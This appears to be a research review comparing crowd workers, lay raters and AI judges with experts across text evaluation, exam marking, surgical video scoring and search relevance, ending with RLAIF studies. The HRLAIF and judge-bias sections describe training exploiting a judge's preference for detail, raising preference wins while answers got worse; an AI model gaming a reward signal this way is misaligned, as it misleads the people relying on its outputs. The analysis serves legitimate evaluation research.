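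The crowd's averaged labels were "medium" 39% to 44% of the time, compared with 17% to 22% for the annotators' labels. Lai and Tetreault suggest that less confident raters chose the middle as the safe option. But the way the researchers combined the ratings could produce this result by itself. They called a text "medium" if its average rating was above 1.8 and at most 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 3. Five people choosing ratings at random would produce about 40% low, 40% medium and 21% high labels. The crowd's labels for the Yahoo posts were similar, at 36% low, 39% medium and 25% high. The crowd's agreement was above zero, so its ratings weren't entirely random, but its final labels contain a lot of noise.

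Neither group received a detailed rubric. The experienced annotators had a practice phase with feedback on their ratings, while the crowd workers passed a qualification test and saw only a few examples. The gap may therefore come from the practice phase as well as earlier experience.

### Simpler guidelines for judging arguments

In a study of argument quality, better instructions brought crowd workers' ratings closer to those of experts. In an earlier project, crowd workers scored arguments on 15 qualities from argumentation theory. Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020), in *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, simplified this task over 14 pilot experiments with four experts trained in linguistics. They cut the scores from 15 to four, reworded the definitions and added examples. They turned the more specific qualities into questions for raters to keep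 in mind, such as whether the justifications are relevant to the author's point.

They then had a new crowd rate 200 arguments from the earlier project, with ten ratings for each. The table gives the agreement between the crowd's ratings and the expert labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Guidelines | Logic | Persuasiveness | Value to the discussion | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
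| Original | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Simplified | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Agreement rose on every quality, most on how much an argument contributes to the discussion. The two crowds consisted of different people, so the guidelines may not explain the whole increase. Still, the new crowd had no special training and didn't take part in the experts' calibration meetings, so the improvement suggests some of the earlier gap came from the task's complexity.

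The simplified guidelines worked worst on longer, more complicated posts from debate forums, where agreement between the crowd and the experts was 0.11 to 0.21. Agreement was 0.31 to 0.33 on restaurant reviews and 0.42 to 0.53 on answers to legal and ethical questions.

The experts often disagreed with each other too, with an alpha of about 0.3 for overall quality in the pilots. One debate post defended censorship, perhaps ironically, and one expert gave it the lowest score for persuasiveness while another gave it the highest. No guideline can make crowd workers agree with experts on a post like this until someone decides how to treat irony.

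The crowd also distinguished less between the qualities than the experts did. On the debate posts, the crowd's scores for different qualities correlated with one another at 0.83 to 0.96, more strongly than the experts' scores did. The workers may have based all four scores on one overall impression, in which case four criteria gave the researchers little more information than one.

### Missing knowledge, low effort or poor instructions

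Crowd workers may do worse because they lack knowledge, because they make little effort for low pay, or because their instructions are poor. Most of the studies compare groups that differ in several of these ways, but the pattern of errors is some evidence of the cause. Careless workers make scattered mistakes, so they disagree with each other as well as with the experts. Workers who share a misunderstanding, or who all lack the same knowledge, can agree with each other and still differ from the experts. The story test and the coherence ratings fit the first pattern, and SummEval fits the second. However, hurried workers might also agree with each other if they all use the same shortcut, such as preferring longer summaries.

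Screening out careless workers tests the role of effort more directly. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) gave a summary-rating test to 200 crowd workers with excellent records on Mechanical Turk. The test included a highlighted instruction to ignore the question and choose particular answers, which 62 of the workers failed to follow. Leaving them out raised the average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41. The test paid the equivalent of about $2 an hour, which may have contributed to the carelessness.

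Only 26 workers made at most one mistake on the test, and 12 of them also completed a longer task. Finding these 12 cost $514. Eight of them compared summaries with a reference summary, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.53, versus 0.08 for 276 unscreened workers.

Yet the screened workers' scores had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores on 50 questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether effort alone makes a crowd worker judge like an expert. An interval that wide would normally come from about ten items, not 50. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their procedure finds workers who agree with each other but doesn't guarantee that those workers are right.

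To test for missing knowledge, researchers need non-experts who are otherwise well prepared. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) compared translators with non-translators who were native speakers of the target language and had an advanced command of the source language. Both groups could understand the original text, so a difference between them would be more likely to come from knowledge of translation.

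An earlier study, *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), compared professional translators with bilingual people without a translation qualification. According to Freitag and colleagues, this line of research showed that professionals could tell human translations from machine translations where crowd workers could not. In another project covering 11 languages, crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and made very few corrections. They may have missed the errors or not bothered to fix them.

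Instructions are the easiest of the three to test because researchers can give different versions to similar people. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), crowd workers judged the truth of political statements using either the full evidence or a language model's summary of it. Those who read the summaries generally agreed with each other more, but they weren't necessarily more accurate, since a summary that leaves out an important fact could mislead everyone.

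Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of judging the faithfulness of story summaries. When people rated a whole summary on a 100-point scale, their scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 18.5 points. When people instead marked each clause as supported or not, and the researchers averaged the marks, the average standard deviation was 6.8 points. Some of this improvement comes from averaging many marks, and different people did the two tasks. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order.

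An experiment could separate the three explanations by randomly assigning crowd workers and specialists to short or detailed instructions, and to ordinary or generous pay. If the two groups still differed when both were well paid, attentive and given detailed instructions, the difference would probably come from knowledge. For translation, crowd workers would get the error scheme, with examples of major and minor errors.

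### Language models compared with crowd workers

In the 2020 translation competition, nearly all the automatic metrics that Freitag and colleagues examined came closer to the professionals' ranking of the machine systems than the competition's own raters did. But the metrics, like the crowd, failed to score human translations as better than machine ones. When the researchers added human translations to the ranking, the metrics' average Kendall's tau with the error scheme fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German, and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese to English.

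Zhang and colleagues compared language models with crowd workers on the same 50 questions. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.96), and two older OpenAI models both reached 0.73. Scores from the three groups of crowd workers, each selected by a different method, had correlations between 0.03 and 0.10. With so few items, the size of the models' lead is very uncertain, but GPT-4 clearly did better than chance and the crowd workers did not.

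The SummEval ratings give a similar result for more recent models, including some from the Qwen 3 family. In *Rating Roulette*, the best agreement between a model and the experts was 0.73, on factual consistency. That is much higher than the crowd workers' agreement with the experts on any criterion, and somewhat below the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.80. But the models' agreement with the experts on fluency was low and sometimes negative, so a model that beats crowd workers on one criterion may still be a poor substitute for an expert on another.

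The strongest models of 2026 would probably do better, since GPT-5.4 and its competitors agreed with financial analysts about as often as the analysts agreed with each other. But SummEval has been public since 2020, so a newer model that closely matched its experts' scores might have been trained on them.

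## Lay raters using expert checklists in health, surgery, exams and law

Most of the crowd workers who judged texts had only brief instructions. In health, school exams and surgery, researchers have given people without professional qualifications the same scoring instruments that professionals use, and sometimes trained them for days. These raters did almost as well as professionals on some tasks and much worse on others.

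### Yes/no questions about health answers

A Google team tested whether narrower questions make raters more consistent (Metwally and McDuff, 2025, *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*). The study covered diabetes, heart disease and obesity, and the language models answered people's health questions using data such as blood tests and readings from wearable devices.

Raters often score such answers on a Likert scale, choosing a number from, say, 1 to 5. The team replaced these scales in three steps.

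1. They started with a broad criterion. An invented example is "How well does the answer use the person's health data?"
2. They broke it into narrow questions with a yes or no answer, such as "Does the answer mention the raised blood sugar?" and "Does it compare the result with the normal range?"
3. The resulting list was too long for people to complete, so they had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro filter it. Gemini read the person's question, the answer and one rubric question at a time, and decided whether the rubric question was relevant.

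The team used the intraclass correlation to compare experts, non-experts and an automated judge. Agreement between raters was significantly higher with yes/no questions than with Likert scales. Filtering the list of questions preserved that agreement and cut evaluation time by more than half, making the method faster than Likert scales. Both experts and non-experts saved time. The automated judge's scores also followed human ratings more closely with yes/no questions, and Metwally and McDuff conclude that the judge matched expert judgment.

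Agreement improves partly because raters have less to decide. Two people may both notice that an answer mentions the blood sugar result but ignores the normal range, yet one gives it a 3 and the other a 4. When asked about each point separately, both answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The person who wrote the questions has already decided how much each point matters. Higher agreement therefore shows only that the raters are more interchangeable.

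The filter was less accurate than the stable agreement suggests. Three medical experts judged which questions were relevant, and Gemini matched their majority with an accuracy of 0.77 and an F1 score of 0.83. If Gemini wrongly dropped about as many questions as it wrongly kept, these figures imply that about 68% of the questions were relevant. Gemini then did only somewhat better than no filter, since keeping every question would have given an accuracy of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.81.

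Replacing the experts' filter with Gemini's didn't reduce agreement between raters, but raters can agree even when the filter has removed a question it should have kept. Because Gemini reads the answer as well, it might drop a question about drug interactions when the answer doesn't mention the person's medication. The answer would then receive no penalty for that omission.

The team also tested whether the scores fell when the answers got worse. A language model answered health questions for 141 people with metabolic conditions, first using their full data, and then without key test results and with an instruction not to use personal data. An automated judge scored both versions. The yes/no scores fell consistently, while the Likert scores fell by less and sometimes didn't fall at all. This shows that narrow questions can detect missing personal data, but not whether a non-expert would notice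 a false statement about a drug.

### Exam markers without teaching experience

Exam boards have long relied on written mark schemes, and some have hired other people to mark because too few teachers were willing. Royal-Dawson and Baird, in *Is teaching experience necessary for reliable marking?*, compared four groups of markers on England's 2003 English test for 14-year-olds: English graduates who had never taught, trainee teachers, teachers with at least three years' experience who had never marked an external exam, and experienced markers.

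All 57 markers had two days of training and marked the same 98 pupils' papers. They also received the chief marker's marks and comments on ten of the papers. The chief marker's marks were the reference standard.

| | English graduates | Trainee teachers | Teachers | Experienced markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with chief marker, whole test | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Shakespeare reading task | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
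| Shakespeare writing task | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Average difference from chief marker, out of 100 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Same final level as chief marker | 58.7% | 61.5% | 62.7% | 58.9% |

The correlations did not differ significantly between the groups on the general reading and writing tasks. The graduates did worse on both Shakespeare tasks, and the trainee teachers did worse on the reading one. Royal-Dawson and Baird suggest that marking the Shakespeare tasks requires classroom knowledge, such as what pupils of this age have learned to write about a play. The graduates had studied English, so they probably didn't lack knowledge of Shakespeare.

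Whichever group marked them, about 40% of pupils got a different final level from the one the chief marker gave, on a six-level scale. Even high correlations allow many such differences. In an analysis of older exams cited by Royal-Dawson and Baird, up to 15% of candidates got a different grade when the correlation was 0.98, and 40% to 50% did when it was 0.90.

In *Towards a new model of marking accuracy* (Suto and Nádas, 2008), about 40 markers in five groups marked answers to 23 questions from a biology exam for students of about 16. Experienced examiners gave the same mark as the principal examiner 94% of the time. The figure was 92% for biology teachers, 89% for biology graduates, 88% for graduates in other subjects and 87% for people without a degree.

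These averages hide a large difference between types of question. On 13 questions, markers only had to match or find a small piece of information, such as a letter or a number, and every group was almost perfect. The other ten required them to evaluate what a student had written, and all the groups did worse. If the groups were equally accurate on the simple questions, the whole seven-point gap between examiners and non-graduates came from these ten. The gap on them would then be

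$$7 \times \frac{23}{10} \approx 16 \text{ percentage points}$$

The markers' highest level of education in any subject predicted their accuracy on the harder questions better than a biology degree, teaching experience or marking experience did. Suto and Nádas think the main skill is following instructions and reading the mark scheme as its author intended. This is consistent with the medical studies in which small language models did as well as larger ones at marking criteria. But each group had only seven to nine people, and the experienced examiners also tended to be better educated, so the study can't fully separate education from experience.

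### Crowds scoring operations

Surgeons also use written instruments to rate one another's technique. For robotic surgery, they usually use the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS). In its common form, a rater watches a video and gives 1 to 5 points for each of five skills: judging depth, using both hands together, working efficiently, applying the right force and controlling the robot. The total ranges from 5 to 25. Surgeons use a similar instrument, GOALS, for keyhole surgery without a robot.

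*Crowdsourced assessment of surgical skills* (2022), a systematic review of 32 studies, found that crowds' scores usually agreed well with surgeons' scores. Most Pearson correlations were between 0.7 and 0.95, but in six studies the agreement was questionable or not statistically significant.

*Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills* (Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2015) reported one of the best results. Twelve surgeons with varying experience used a robot to close a pig's bladder. The crowd completed 600 assessments in under five hours, while seven expert surgeons took 14 days to rate the 12 videos. The crowd's assessments cost 75 cents each, or $37.50 per video.

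*Measuring to Improve* (Ghani, Miller and colleagues, 2016) studied clips of 12 practising surgeons removing patients' prostates. *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023) used the same operation on a simulator. *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues, 2023) studied keyhole removal of the oesophagus, a long operation for cancer.

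| Study | Crowd ratings per video or clip | Expert ratings per video or clip | Agreement between crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holst and colleagues | 50 | 7 | Correlation 0.95 |
| Ghani and colleagues | About 39 | About 5 | Correlation 0.78 |
| Olsen and colleagues | 22 to 45 | 2 | Described as very low |
| Ketel and colleagues | About 31 | 2 | Intraclass correlation 0.18 |

Crowds did better on short, simple tasks and when the surgeons' skills differed widely. Olsen and colleagues point out that many earlier studies used basic exercises and compared complete beginners with experts. Lay raters can easily see mistakes such as a dropped needle. Consultant surgeons performed all the operations on the oesophagus, so raters had to notice smaller differences in a procedure that lasts hours.

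Some crowds could identify the weakest surgeons. In the prostate study, the crowd and the surgeon raters consistently ranked the low scorers in the same order. Ketel and colleagues found that the crowd and the experts agreed on which of eight operations was the worst but not on how to rank the rest.

Even when a crowd ranks surgeons well, its scores may be useless for deciding who passes. Colleagues gave the prostate surgeons total scores ranging from 15.8 to 21.7, while the crowd's ranged only from 19.2 to 20.9. With a pass mark of 18, at least one surgeon would fail on the colleagues' scores, but none would fail on the crowd's.

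On the oesophagus clips, the crowd and the experts both gave an average of 14.34 points out of 20, but they agreed poorly on individual clips. The experts' scores for single clips ranged from 7.5 to 19.5, and the crowd's from 12.8 to 15.6. Some of the experts' wider range is noise, since an average of two experts varies more than an average of 31 people. But the crowd also seems to have missed real differences, since the experts' scores correlated at 0.76 with a more detailed assessment of the whole operation, compared with 0.19 for the crowd's.

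The same experts made the detailed assessment, so their first impression may have influenced both scores. Blood loss, a more independent check, had a correlation of −0.81 with the experts' total scores and −0.39 with the crowd's, so patients tended to lose less blood in the operations that the experts rated highly. Both figures are very uncertain because there were only eight operations. Neither group's scores were clearly related to the surgical team's experience.

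Olsen, Konge and Bjerrum, who had worked on the systematic review, also took part in the simulator study, which had a negative result. The researchers recruited 149 volunteers through a Danish association for patients who want to contribute to research. The volunteers rated videos of five novices, five surgeons experienced in other robotic operations and five specialists in prostate removal. When asked whether they would trust the surgeon to operate on them, they said yes for 49% of the novices' videos and 52% of the specialists'.

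The volunteers gave specialists higher average scores than novices on all three parts of the operation, by 0.5 to 2.9 points, but only the largest difference was statistically significant. The two expert raters' scores did separate novices from specialists, but the researchers tested the experts' total for all three parts and the volunteers' scores on each part separately, where random variation has a larger effect. The experts didn't reliably separate the middle group from either of the others.

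Agreement among experts also varies widely, and low agreement limits how closely a crowd can match them. The experts' reliability was 0.89 for the pig operations, 0.61 for the simulator, and an average of only 0.49 in *Intraoperative robotic-assisted low anterior rectal resection performance assessment using procedure-specific binary metrics*, a study of bowel surgery.

Some companies also sell crowd scoring. Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the evaluators*, sent 70 videos of gallbladder and hernia operations to C-SATS, a company that trains non-experts to score surgery. Senior trainees and practising surgeons received almost identical average scores, 20.21 and 20.25 for gallbladder removal and 20.45 and 20.46 for hernia repair. The company reported that its raters' reliability was above 0.9 but didn't release the data.

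No surgeons scored those videos, so it is unclear whether the raters missed differences in skill or the two groups performed equally well. The participants also chose which videos to submit. Scores did rise with the number of operations a surgeon had performed (correlations of 0.65 and 0.54), but not among the trainees, who would benefit most from the feedback.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

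The high correlations in surgery are for ratings averaged over dozens of people. Averaging cancels out individual mistakes, though not mistakes that everyone makes, so a single crowd worker may be a poor judge even when the crowd does well.

Suppose the experts' verdict on a video is $q$, and a rater's score is

$$x = q + s + e$$

where $s$ is an error that all non-expert raters share on that video and $e$ is the rater's own random error. Averaging $k$ raters leaves $s$ unchanged and reduces the variance of the random part to $\sigma_e^2/k$. If the three parts are independent, the correlation between the crowd's average and the experts' verdict is

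$$r_k = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2/k}}$$

In the table, the standard deviation is 2 points for the experts' verdicts across videos and 4 points for each rater's random error. The last column adds a shared error with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Raters per video | Correlation with experts, random error only | Correlation with experts, random and shared error |
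|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

With one rater per video, the two crowds look almost the same. With 50, the crowd without shared error is an excellent substitute for the experts, while the crowd with shared error would barely improve even with another 450 people.

Agreement within the crowd won't reveal a shared error, just as it won't with a panel of LLM judges. The averages of two separate crowds of 50 would correlate at 0.96 if the raters shared the error and at 0.93 if they didn't.

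The Danish volunteers may be an example of shared error. Their ratings had a reliability of 0.29. If that figure describes a single volunteer, the average of 33 volunteers, the typical number per video, would have a reliability of about 0.93. Another 33 volunteers would then have given nearly the same averages, so recruiting more would probably not have made the scores much more useful. By contrast, the correlation of 0.95 in the pig study leaves little room for shared error in how the crowd ordered the videos, though the crowd could still have been uniformly too lenient.

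Raters can share errors for reasons other than missing knowledge. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) found in *The Crowd is Made of People* that crowd workers' labels varied with fatigue, the time of day, earlier items and whether an option appeared on the left. If every rater sees the same answer on the left, averaging preserves any preference for that side, but the preference can cancel out if half the raters see that answer on the right. Giving raters the items in different orders does the same for fatigue. In the English exam study, all the markers received the papers in the same order, so tiredness could have affected everyone's marks on the same pupils.

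A validation study should therefore use the same number of raters as will be used in practice. A developer who plans to have one person mark each criterion can't rely on a correlation obtained with 50 raters.

### Relevant documents in search and law

In litigation, lawyers often search large document collections for anything relevant to the case, and they may have junior colleagues or outside reviewers do the first reading. Researchers who test search engines have studied a similar task. They collect judgments of which documents are relevant to a query, then check how well each engine finds those documents.

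Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three kinds of judge. "Gold standard" judges were task experts who had written the search topic, "silver standard" judges were task experts who had not written it, and "bronze standard" judges were not experts and had not written it. Agreement between the groups was low.

The silver judges are specialists too, so a lack of expertise can't be the only reason they disagree with the gold judges. They have only the topic author's description, while she knows what she wanted to find and why. A rubric has the same weakness when its author doesn't state her purpose, as with the word "today" in the fever example.

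Modern test collections often leave out the longer explanations of search topics that older ones included, so assessors have more freedom to decide what the person searching meant. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) had assessors rejudge documents for a 2019 test collection and found low agreement, although the ranking of the search systems was stable.

Search researchers have seen since the 1960s that judges can disagree about documents while the rankings of search systems stay stable. But Bailey and colleagues found that the choice of judges could affect how search systems compared with one another. Stable rankings are also little help to a lawyer looking for the one email that decides a case, because errors that cancel out across hundreds of searches still matter in a single search.

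Contract review probably involves both easy and hard judgments for a non-expert. With a checklist, a junior lawyer or outside reviewer can find out whether a contract limits the supplier's liability and copy down the amount. To decide whether the limit is acceptable, they need to know the client's business and what the other side would concede. If researchers compared these reviewers with senior lawyers and reported only overall accuracy, the reviewers could score well by getting many easy clauses right, even if they judged the difficult ones poorly.

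### Matching the rater to the criterion

Royal-Dawson and Baird propose choosing exam markers by two features of a question. If the mark scheme can list every acceptable answer, a machine or a trained person without subject knowledge can mark it. They cite trials in which non-specialists marked selected chemistry questions reliably and a French listening paper with very few errors. If the scheme has to be vague because good answers vary, the marker needs to know the subject. If the question also depends heavily on a particular course, the marker should be a teacher.

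The same division explains much of the evidence from other fields. Non-experts can usually check whether an answer contains a fact that the rubric names. Large groups of non-experts can also score simple surgical exercises and sometimes pick out very poor performances. But non-experts are poor substitutes for experts at judging a complex operation, deciding how serious an unlisted fault is, or guessing what another person wanted.

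Developers have to compare experts and non-experts on each criterion, because they can't always tell in advance which criteria will cause trouble. *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* (Meadows and Billington, 2010) reports a study in which 359 examiners, trainee teachers and undergraduates marked 199 partial exam papers in English. Overall, the groups were equally accurate. Examiners were more consistent than undergraduates, though some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners. Some questions were harder for certain groups, and obvious features such as the number of marks available didn't predict which ones.

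## Training on AI feedback compared with training on human feedback

Developers also train language models on an AI judge's verdicts, so they can test the judge by comparing the resulting models. They can train one model on people's labels and another on the judge's labels for the same answers, then ask people which model's answers they prefer. A judge could disagree with people on many individual items and still produce an equally good model.

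The best-known comparison of this kind came out about even, but the people whose labels the judge replaced weren't specialists.

### From a preference label to a trained model

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study first released in 2023, started with a baseline language model that had already been trained on example answers. The team then trained a reward model on labelled pairs of answers and used its scores to train the language model further.

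The reward model's loss on each pair is

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r_w$ is its score for the answer that the label prefers and $r_l$ its score for the other. If it scores the preferred answer one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Reducing the loss over thousands of pairs moves the scores towards whatever the labels reward.

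The language model's training then maximises the average of

$$(1-\beta)\,r(x,y) - \beta\,D_{KL}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model has moved from the baseline. Without this penalty, the model may drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, a light penalty.

To produce the AI labels, the team gave a language model the prompt, both answers and general rating instructions, then recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They repeated this with the answers in the opposite order and averaged the results. Each label was a pair of probabilities, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for the other.

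Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was the first to use written principles for AI preference labels. It used a model to label only harmlessness, and people still labelled helpfulness. The principles were general, unlike a rubric that a paediatrician writes for one question about a baby's fever. The paper also didn't compare AI labels with human labels for the same purpose, which Lee and colleagues later set out to do.

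### An even result on summaries and conversations

The team used existing collections of human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and about replies in conversations with an AI assistant. PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023, relabelled the same pairs of summaries and replies. The models being trained were much smaller versions of PaLM 2. People then ranked the trained models' answers or, for the harmlessness task, rated each one as harmless or harmful. The table also gives results statistically adjusted for answer length.

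| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels | Human labels, length-adjusted | AI labels, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% | 78% | 91% |

People preferred the summaries of the model trained on AI feedback to those of the model trained on human feedback 50% of the time, and its replies on the helpfulness task 52% of the time. Neither difference between the models was statistically significant. The model trained on AI feedback was significantly more harmless, but the harmless rate doesn't measure whether replies were useful.

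More than half of the improvement in summaries came from length. The models trained on human labels and on AI labels both wrote summaries of just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline, and people tend to prefer longer summaries. Human labels can therefore teach a model to write longer summaries, just as AI labels can. On another set of human preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after adjustment for length.

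The AI labels matched the human ones on 78.0% of summary pairs with the best instructions, 69.1% of helpful replies and 72.1% of harmless ones. The paper compares the 78.0% with agreement of 73% to 77% between people. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the team tested the AI labels only on summary pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, and those pairs are presumably easier.

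Reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels. For summaries, the AI-trained model chose the preferred answer 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the human-trained model. For helpful replies, the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. The human-trained models had an advantage because their training labels and the test labels came from the same source. People still liked the language models trained with either kind of reward model equally well.

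The study contained no expert labels, so it doesn't show that AI labels can replace them. Choosing between two summaries of a Reddit post doesn't require a professional qualification, and the evaluators at the end weren't judging specialist work either. An evaluator without medical training might well prefer an answer about the baby's fever that is fluent and reassuring but recommends ibuprofen. Lee and colleagues write that in fields such as medicine and law, experts trained to assign preferences under strict policies should be the gold standard.

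### Errors that cancel and errors that training pursues

A judge's labels can be wrong quite often and still train a good model, provided the errors have nothing to do with what is in the answers. Suppose experts prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and a careless judge copies their labels but flips 30% of them at random. A then wins in

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

of the labels. The preference is weaker, but A still comes out ahead. With enough labels, a reward model would give A a lead of 0.49 points instead of 1.39, since those are the score differences that correspond to 62% and 80%. The order survives any rate of random flips below 50%, although a smaller lead takes more labels to detect.

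An experiment by Lee and colleagues is consistent with this. They replaced the large AI judge with the smallest PaLM 2 model, which agreed with people on only 62.7% of the clear summary pairs. In 56% of cases it chose the same position, usually the second, whichever summary was there. People still preferred the resulting model's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large judge. A bias toward the second position does little harm when each pair is judged in both orders. The reward model trained on the small judge's labels matched human preferences 66.4% of the time, so it was apparently more accurate than the labels.

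Errors that always favour the same trait don't cancel. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is

$$s = q + b\,t$$

where $q$ is the quality that an expert would see, $t$ is the amount of some trait, such as detail, and $b$ is how much the judge overrates that trait. If one more unit of detail lowers the quality by $c$, the judge's score changes by $b - c$. Whenever $b$ is larger than $c$, training adds detail and makes the answers worse. More labels from the same judge only make the reward model surer of the mistake.

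The judge in the fever example misses ibuprofen when an answer calls it Nurofen. A model in training writes many versions of its answer, and the judge doesn't penalize those that say "Nurofen". Training would then discourage the word "ibuprofen" without discouraging the drug. In a test of finished chatbots, the same error affects only the answers that happen to use the brand name.

A judge that is equally strict with every answer does no such damage, because it still ranks the answers in the same order. The overall agreement rate counts harmless errors and consistent biases equally, so it is a poor guide to how well a judge's labels will train a model.

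### Preferred more often but satisfactory less often

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found a consistent bias of this kind in work at the Chinese company Tencent. They used GPT-3.5 to label answers to 18,500 prompts, trained a chatbot on the labels and had about 20 people evaluate it on 240 new prompts. The evaluators preferred the trained chatbot's answers 58% of the time, but they judged 140 of its answers satisfactory, down from 151 before training.

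Most of the preferred answers improved on already satisfactory ones by adding detail or a better layout. When a prompt asked for the cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, both versions of the chatbot correctly gave $28.75. The evaluators preferred the trained version's answer because it also showed how to calculate the tip. But when asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the trained version added a long commentary that contained mistakes, and the evaluators marked the answer as unsatisfactory.

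The team compared samples of GPT-3.5's labels with people's and found that agreement varied widely by type of prompt. For maths and multiple-choice questions, they then switched to what they call hybrid labelling, in which GPT-3.5 first checked each final answer against the known correct one, then compared the reasoning of the answers that were right. The table shows how often the labels matched people's, followed by the number of satisfactory answers out of 20.

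| Type of prompt | Basic labels correct | Hybrid labels correct | Before training | After basic training | After hybrid training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | 78% | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% | 12 | 11 | 15 |
| Maths | 56% | 80% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reasoning | 57% | 57% | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Summaries | 57% | 57% | 16 | 14 | 16 |

The 57% figure combines results for reasoning, summaries and reading comprehension. On multiple-choice questions, the basic labels were no better than chance, but GPT-3.5 still tended to favour the more detailed and better-presented answer. The chatbot could learn that preference without learning anything about which option was correct.

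Hybrid labelling brought the total to 156 satisfactory answers out of 240 and cost only about a tenth more than basic labelling. There were 20 prompts of each type, and most of the changes in the table amount to one or two answers, so they could be due to chance. The drop after training on basic labels is more credible because the chatbot's average score on four standard tests also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps, while its reward kept rising. With hybrid labels, the average score stayed at 47.3.

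More accurate labels didn't always improve the chatbot's answers. On maths questions, the labels became much more accurate, but the chatbot still answered only five of the 20 prompts satisfactorily. A reward model can reward correct solutions only if the chatbot sometimes writes them, and this chatbot may have been too weak at maths to do so often.

Li and colleagues didn't train a version on human labels, so they can't show whether human labels would have avoided the problem. Ordinary annotators might also have preferred the extra detail, since the evaluators did when they compared answers. The team found the loss only because they also asked whether each answer was satisfactory on its own.

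### Using human labels to correct the judge's

If an AI judge errs mostly on certain kinds of answer, people could label just those. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find those answers without first knowing the right labels.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on the labels.
2. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. A label that conflicts with the pattern in the others ends up near the bottom.
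3. They reverse the labels at the very bottom, which are probably wrong, and send the next group to people.
4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, counted several times over, and the AI labels they trust most. Then they repeat the process.

After five rounds, people had labelled 6% of the pairs in a collection of assistant conversations and 7% in a collection of summaries. The researchers used the final reward model to relabel all the pairs and trained a language model on the new labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model's answers with the answers the model gave before this training.

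| Labels used in training | Conversations: preferred to the untrained model | Summaries: preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted labels did better than a full set of human labels. Xu and colleagues think this is because the full set contained annotators' mistakes, which the reward model smoothed out. But the lead is only two or three points, and it depends on the judgments of Claude, which might share some of GPT-4o's preferences. Shared preferences can't fully explain the lead, because the model trained on GPT-4o's labels alone came last in both columns.

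The reward models' accuracy is hard to interpret because they matched the human labels on about 90% of test pairs, while the people who labelled summaries for the collection Lee and colleagues used agreed with each other only 73% to 77% of the time. The test pairs may have been unusually clear, or their labels unusually consistent. If so, the method might reveal fewer of the judge's errors on tasks where people often disagree, as experts do in many of the studies of overall verdicts.

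Lee and colleagues found AI labels as good as human ones for helpful conversation, but GPT-4o's labels on conversations brought no improvement, so that finding does not always hold. The two teams used different judges, training methods and evaluators, and it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

### A small trusted set

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, October 2026) used trusted labels in another way. It took about 155,000 preferences from users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the same pairs and matched the users 68% of the time. That is close to the rate Lee and colleagues found on conversations with a model from 2023, perhaps because users' choices are too inconsistent for any judge to match them much more often.

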